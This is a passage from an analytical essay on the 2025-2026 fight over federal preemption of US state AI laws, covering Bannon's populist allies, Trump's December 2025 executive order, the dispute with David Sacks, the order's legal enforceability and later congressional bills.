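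Trump's voters leaned against banning state AI laws without a federal standard to replace them, but Steinhauser's claim is too strong. Republicans liked the version with a federal standard, so Trump had chosen his words well when he called for "one Federal Standard." Preemption was also unlikely to cause a revolt among Republicans. In the Demand Progress poll, 40 percent of them said they would be less likely to vote for a member of Congress who supported it, and 35 percent said they would be more likely to.

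Republicans were much closer to Bannon on whether government should regulate AI at all. In the same poll, 82 percent of them wanted developers to meet national safety standards before releasing new models, and 62 percent worried more about too little AI regulation than too much. They seemed to care less about whether the federal government or the states did the regulating.

### Bannon, Hawley and Greene

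Hawley had the most power of the three because he could vote on the defence bill, help to hold it up and write laws of his own. His reasons were the most concrete. According to The Washington Stand, he told a radio programme that the provision would stop states from banning deepfake pornography and protecting children online, and that "no regulation that touches AI" could survive it. UnHerd (2025) reported that he blamed the industry's lobbying for the idea's persistence, which he said "shows what money can do." When the provision failed, he wrote that it was terrible "and should remain OUT."

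Yet when Fox News asked Senator Josh Hawley in December about the argument that Congress should create one national standard, he said he agreed, and added that "we can start by banning chat bots for minors." He had introduced a bipartisan bill to do this, the GUARD Act, in October.

Greene defended the states' authority itself, writing on 20 November that states must keep the right to make laws "on AI and anything else for the benefit of their state." She had promised in June to oppose any later attempt to limit that authority, according to Fox 10 Phoenix's *MTG says again she will oppose Trump's Big Beautiful Bill*. But she had little left to bargain with. She had fallen out with Trump, and four days before her post she had said that his positions on visas for foreign workers were "not America first," as Michigan Public's *Marjorie Taylor Greene says Trump policies are 'not America first'*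 (2025) reported. The day after her post, she announced that she would leave Congress in January 2026, which freed her from the threat of a primary challenge but limited what she could promise her colleagues.

Bannon held no office, so he could only put pressure on people who did. Unlike Greene, he had not broken with Trump. He also had broader objections than Greene or Hawley. Hawley's worries about children and Greene's about federalism would make sense even if AI were an ordinary technology. Bannon thought a few men were building something nobody understood. "You have no idea where these things are going to end up," he told NBC.

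A strict federal law that overrode state laws would have divided Bannon's allies in Congress. Hawley could have voted for it if it protected minors. Greene would have had to oppose it if she meant "anything else" literally. Bannon would probably have liked the strictness and disliked the loss of state power. Other Republicans who had fought the moratorium in June were similarly divided. Blackburn still wanted federal standards. Johnson told Fox News that he doubted Congress could write good ones and that "we'd be far better off if we passed a lot fewer laws."

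### Agreement with the left

On the same day as Greene's post, Markey and Senator Elizabeth Warren, also a Massachusetts Democrat, called the moratorium "a massive giveaway to Big Tech," a criticism Bannon could have made himself. Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act, described the opposition as "a coalition of almost everyone against a few extreme tech billionaires." Bores had a personal stake, because Leading the Future, a political fund with $100 million from technology investors, had just chosen him as the first candidate it would try to defeat.

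Democrats and Bannon's Republican allies were hardly a coalition. They mostly worked separately, each trying to persuade their own party. Markey wrote only to Democrats, and all 81 signers of the House letter were Democrats. This separation may have suited both sides, since a letter from Warren was unlikely to persuade Republicans and a Democrat had little to gain from Bannon's endorsement. Democrats also disagreed among themselves about the AI industry. Governor Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania had said in June that his state was "all in on AI."

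Left and right also wanted to save different laws. Both mentioned children and deepfakes, but Warren and Markey added algorithmic discrimination and the environmental effects of data centres, while The Daily Signal's example was a Texas law against using AI to censor viewpoints online. As long as the states kept their powers, Massachusetts and Texas could each have the kind of law they preferred. A national standard would have forced Warren and Bannon to argue about which of these laws to keep.

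## The executive order of December 2025 and the quarrel with David Sacks

While Congress was still negotiating the defence bill, the White House was preparing to act without it. A draft executive order titled "Eliminating State Law Obstruction of National AI Policy" leaked on 19 November 2025, the day after Trump called for "one Federal Standard." Trump was expected to sign it that Friday, according to Nguyen's *David Sacks tried to kill state AI laws*, but he did not. He signed a revised version on 11 December, four days after congressional leaders released a defence bill without preemption.

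### The draft and the order

An executive order can direct federal officials but not the states, so the White House planned to have federal agencies pressure the states. The signed order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), gave the attorney general 30 days to set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job would be to challenge state AI laws. The commerce secretary had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws and refer some of them to the task force.

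States on the list would also become ineligible for "non-deployment" money from BEAD, the funds left after they had paid for their broadband projects. This was likely to be more than $21 billion, about half the programme, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Issues Order Pledging to Withhold BEAD Funds From States* (2025). Other agencies had to work out whether they could put similar conditions on their discretionary grants.

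All of this was in the leaked draft too. The White House mainly changed the tone and the plans for future legislation. In the draft, the White House had attacked California's SB 53 and blamed state laws on a "fear-based regulatory capture strategy" (Hendrix, 2025, *White House Circulates Draft Executive Order Targeting State AI Laws*). It dropped both passages from the final order but kept Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination as its example of a bad law. It also added that a national framework should protect children, prevent censorship, respect copyrights and safeguard communities. Davis had accused AI companies in July of harming children, silencing conservatives and stealing copyrighted work, so someone in the White House had probably been listening to the populists. But these protections were only goals for a law that Congress had yet to write.

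The limits on preemption were also new. Trump told Sacks and his science adviser to draft legislation for Congress, but barred them from proposing to preempt state laws on child safety, data centres and computing infrastructure (apart from general permitting reforms), or state governments' own use of AI. He also left room to exempt "other topics as shall be determined." Pfefferkorn (2025), writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, read the child-safety clause as a sign that the executive branch should not interfere with state crackdowns on AI-generated child abuse images. A commentary from the National Education Policy Center replied that the exemption covers only what Sacks may recommend to Congress. The text supports the second reading. The Justice Department would look foolish if it sued over a child-safety law, but nothing in the clause stops its task force from doing so.

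Much of the alarm over the draft was about Sacks. Agencies would have had to consult him on the lawsuits, the list of laws, and new federal rules on disclosure and deception. A policy adviser close to the White House told Nguyen that "power grab" was too strong but that the draft was "definitely a consolidation" of Sacks's power. Nguyen also wrote that the draft left out the federal bodies with AI expertise, including the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. This is slightly overstated, because agencies would also have consulted the president's science adviser, who ran that office.

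Sacks kept all of these roles in the signed order and gained another, because agencies now also had to consult him about their discretionary grants. He would also write the legislation with the science adviser instead of the director of legislative affairs. Semafor's *Trump is betting his presidency on AI. Can he sell it?* reports that Trump and Sacks "quietly scaled back" the order. They scaled back the rhetoric and the plans for Congress, but not the lawsuits, the broadband conditions or Sacks's part in carrying them out.

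### The populists' alternatives

Bannon devoted part of his show on 21 November to the leaked draft. When word spread in early December that Trump would sign an order after all, War Room ran a long segment against it in an attempt to repeat its summer success, Nguyen reported. But this time the decision was Trump's alone, so viewers had no vote to call their senators about. People familiar with the White House thought that Susie Wiles, his chief of staff, had the best chance of stopping him.

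Populists therefore sent the White House two alternative drafts for Trump to sign in the week of 8 December, which groups on the right concerned with AI and the family had helped write, according to Axios' *MAGA scrambles to influence Trump's AI executive order*. One would have made "human flourishing" the main aim of national AI policy, and defined it as national security, middle-class prosperity, family health and human well-being. It would also have set up a working group co-chaired by federal officials and the National Governors Association. The other would have opposed only "woke" state laws, meaning those that allegedly discriminate by race, sex or another protected characteristic.

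Joe Allen praised both drafts on War Room. Wes Hodges of the Heritage Foundation called it "extreme" to strike down every state AI law because of "a few bad apples." The draft on "woke" laws conceded quite a lot by accepting that the president should target some state laws, presumably including Colorado's. Axios' *States defiant in face of Trump's AI executive order* (2025) reported that Governor Cox of Utah also called for a populist alternative, but that the White House adopted neither draft. The signed order has no federal-state working group, and its complaint about Colorado was already in the November leak.

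### Bannon against Sacks

On 30 November the New York Times published an investigation of Sacks by Cecilia Kang and colleagues, which JL's *White House AI/Crypto Tsar Accused of Self-Dealing Policy Advocacy* (2025) reproduces. Sacks was an unpaid "special government employee" and could keep working at his venture capital firm, Craft Ventures. The reporters counted 708 technology investments he still held directly or through the firm, at least 449 of them in companies with ties to AI. Bannon told them that "the tech bros are out of control" and were leading the White House "down the road to perdition with this ascendant technocratic oligarchy."

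A week later Bannon told Axios that catering to "arrogant" technology companies was a trap for Trump, and predicted that the "tech bros" would be "the first to jump ship" when the midterm campaign turned ugly. After Trump signed the order on 11 December, Bannon wrote in a text message, quoted in Axios' *Trump signs executive order targeting state AI laws*, that Sacks had "face-planted twice" in Congress and "now completely misleads the President on preemption."

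Bannon had also gone to Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida residence, to lobby against Sacks's policies. Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025) reports that shortly afterwards he called Sacks's conflicts of interest secondary: "My bigger problem is his judgment." He thought Sacks cared about the industry's dominance and ignored public safety. He also feared that Sacks and his allies would seek a taxpayer bailout if AI investments collapsed. Sacks had called for the government to rescue Silicon Valley Bank two years earlier, but in November he had written, "There will be no federal bailout for AI."

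In his last attack of the month, a statement to The Hill, Bannon called the measure "an entirely unenforceable EO" and accused the tech bros of trying to "turn POTUS MAGA base away from him while they line their pockets." AlterNet's *MAGA slams Trump for 'humiliating' and 'entirely unenforceable' assault on states' rights* quotes the statement.

All of these remarks portray Trump as the victim of his advisers, which is hard to reconcile with his own actions. He had publicly demanded preemption in November, after the Senate had already rejected it once, and he defended the order himself at the signing. A little evidence suggests that he misunderstood the subject. He said that AI companies could not succeed if they "had to get 50 different approvals from 50 different states," but most state AI laws deal with deepfakes or disclosure and require no approval. He may, however, have been thinking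 of data centres, which do need permits and which he discussed in the same remarks, and nothing shows that Sacks gave him the idea.

Bannon never explained why he blamed Sacks rather than Trump, but he had good tactical reasons. He needed access to Trump, and most of his audience had voted for Trump. If Sacks had misled the president, Trump could drop the policy without admitting a mistake, and War Room's listeners could oppose it without feeling disloyal. The emphasis on judgment may have served the same purpose, because Trump's White House had granted the ethics waivers that let Sacks keep his investments. Sacks was a fair target anyway, given his part in the order. Allen was less careful than Bannon, and said on War Room that if Trump signed, he would "incur the outrage of everyone who believed in him."

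### Sacks's answer

Sacks denied that the order was an amnesty or a moratorium. He called it "a statement of principles and a set of tools" for resisting the most onerous state laws, and said the administration would not challenge all of them, according to The Center Square's *GOP lawmakers silent on Trump's EO punishing state AI guardrails*. His denial is accurate in that the order suspended no state law, and Bannon's phrase "AI Amnesty" fits the order less well than it fit the budget bill. But Sacks also helped decide which laws counted as onerous.

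Like the American Enterprise Institute, Sacks argued that AI is interstate commerce and so a federal matter. In a post quoted by the law firm Goodwin (2025), he wrote that developers may design a model in one state, train it in a second, run it in a third and deliver it over national networks. This is a good argument for a federal law but a much weaker one for an executive order, because the Constitution gives the power over interstate commerce to Congress, which had just declined to use it.

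Sacks addressed the conflict of interest allegations on *All-In*, the podcast he hosts with other investors. He said he had sold "hundreds of millions of dollars" of holdings and that "it's actually cost me a lot of money to serve." He added that the Office of Government Ethics had approved his waivers. His spokeswoman told the Times that the "conflict of interest narrative is false." Kathleen Clark, who studies government ethics at Washington University in St. Louis, called the documents "sham ethics waivers."

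Outsiders can't settle this, because Sacks's public filings omit the value of his remaining stakes and the dates of his sales. The number 449 is also a poor measure of how much he stood to gain, since a venture capital firm may own tiny shares of many companies. Still, someone with even a few large stakes in AI companies would ordinarily be kept away from decisions about which AI laws to attack.

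### The silence in Congress

Blackburn, who had killed the moratorium in July, welcomed the order. "President Trump is right," she wrote on 12 December, adding that the country needed federal standards to protect "kids, creators, consumers, and conservatives." She promised to work with him on the framework. The Center Square found that no Republican member of Congress known for caution about AI had condemned the order by that afternoon. Hawley, Greene and Johnson, who had all opposed the moratorium, said nothing.

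This was less than a day after the signing, so some of them may just have been slow. AlterNet does quote Greene as a critic of the order, but in the quotation she refuses to vote for a bill that "lets AI run wild for the next 10 years," probably the budget bill. Two days before the signing, Hawley had told Everett (2025), in *AI regulation delays plague Congress*, "We shouldn't be doing a moratorium. We should be doing something, though." According to The Hill, Republicans who worried about AI were unhappy that Trump had bypassed Congress but avoided criticising him directly, while he contacted lawmakers to win them over.

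The governors had softened too. Sanders had opposed preemption in November, but before the signing her spokesman praised Trump's leadership on AI. DeSantis said the order didn't worry him because it "doesn't apply against the states directly," according to Axios' *Why Trump's AI executive order could crumble in court*. He continued to pursue his own AI bill.

Bannon's alliance had worked when its members could strike a provision out of a bill. A senator could do that and still vote for the president's budget, as Blackburn did. They couldn't vote on the order, so opposing it meant saying publicly that Trump was wrong. Blackburn also had a reason to be pleased, since she had wanted a federal law to protect children and performers all along, and Trump was now asking for something like it. Bannon was largely alone among Republicans in attacking the order, and even he wouldn't attack Trump.

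### Was it unenforceable?

Bannon was right that Trump could not cancel state laws by executive order. The Brennan Center's *Trump's AI Order Is More Bark than Bite* (2025) explains that the Constitution doesn't give the president that power and Congress hadn't delegated it. Colorado's law therefore remained valid after the order. But federal officials could still sue states and withhold money from them, so the order's effect depended on whether courts would side with the federal government.

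The planned lawsuits relied partly on the dormant Commerce Clause, a doctrine that stops states from unduly burdening interstate commerce even when Congress has passed no law. Jed Stiglitz, who directs the Center for Law and AI at Cornell University, told Axios that the core of this argument requires a state law to discriminate against other states, for example by favouring local companies. A safety or bias rule that treats everyone alike is hard to attack on that ground, but courts have used the doctrine to strike down strict state health and safety laws, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

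The broadband conditions also had legal problems. In 1987 the Supreme Court let Congress withhold 5 percent of highway money from states with a drinking age below 21, because the condition concerned road safety and the penalty was mild. In 2012 it refused to let Congress threaten all of a state's Medicaid money to make the state expand the programme. Morrison Foerster says that courts have generally held the executive branch to the same limits, and agencies must also follow the law that created the grant. The administration seems to have anticipated this, since the order required the Commerce Department to explain how a patchwork of AI laws "threatens to undermine BEAD-funded deployments." That would be difficult to argue for money left over after deployment.

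Yet a state can win such a case and still suffer from it. Charlie Bullock, the LawAI researcher who had analysed the July moratorium, told Nguyen that the most effective part of the draft might be its "chilling effect on state legislation," because a state could wait a long time to get its money back. This was a better criticism of the order than Bannon's claim that it was entirely unenforceable. If that had been true, War Room would have had little reason to spend early December warning about it.

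In 2026, Musk's company xAI sued to block Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, the Justice Department joined the suit, and enforcement stopped. The claim that the order was "entirely unenforceable" was therefore wrong as a prediction, at least if it meant that states could ignore the order.

It is less clear how much the order contributed. xAI could have sued, and the Justice Department could have joined, without it. But Trump had singled out this law and told the department to create a team for such cases, which probably made its involvement more likely. Colorado was also already reconsidering the law. The governor had doubts when he signed it in 2024, and in August 2025, before the draft order leaked, the legislature postponed its start from February to June 2026. The halt in enforcement is not a ruling that the law is unconstitutional, so it is weak evidence of how the administration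 would do against a state determined to fight.

The order did not deter most states. Fortune (2026) reported that six months after the signing, states were "increasingly" regulating AI while Congress stalled. But one of their main subjects was how chatbots interact with children, which Trump had told Sacks to exempt from preemption in the federal bill. States may have felt safer regulating that than passing another law like Colorado's.

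### Preemption in 2026

In March 2026 the White House published the legislative framework the order had called for, and asked Congress to override state AI laws. Sacks left his post as AI and crypto adviser the same month. As a special government employee, he could serve only for a limited time. Bannon told Axios that Sacks "brought policies that have been resoundingly defeated — FULL STOP," according to Raw Story's *Steve Bannon scorches departing Trump czar*.

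That was a fair description of Congress, which had twice refused to preempt state laws, but it understated Sacks's influence. According to Kahn's *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (2026), he and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta helped persuade Trump in May not to sign an order that would have created a government testing regime for advanced models. By June Sacks was co-chair of the president's council of science advisers. Trump signed a milder order on 2 June, with a voluntary review period of 30 days instead of the 90 in an earlier version. Sacks called the change a "game changer," according to MLex's *White House advisor Sacks calls 30-day review period 'game changer'* (2026). Bannon had wanted mandatory testing, so on this question Sacks, whom he had declared defeated, got much more of what he wanted than Bannon did.

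On preemption, Congress moved away from Sacks. The draft bill that Obernolte and Trahan released in June proposed preempting state laws for three years, rather than the original moratorium's ten, and offered federal rules in exchange. By early December 2026 Trahan had her own revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, which would leave stronger state laws in place. The two other main proposals for regulating the most advanced models would do the same, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). None of the three had become law. One of them, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model, which Bannon had asked Trump for in May. Schiff, a California Democrat, led the prosecution at Trump's first impeachment trial, so Bannon may find it awkward to support him.
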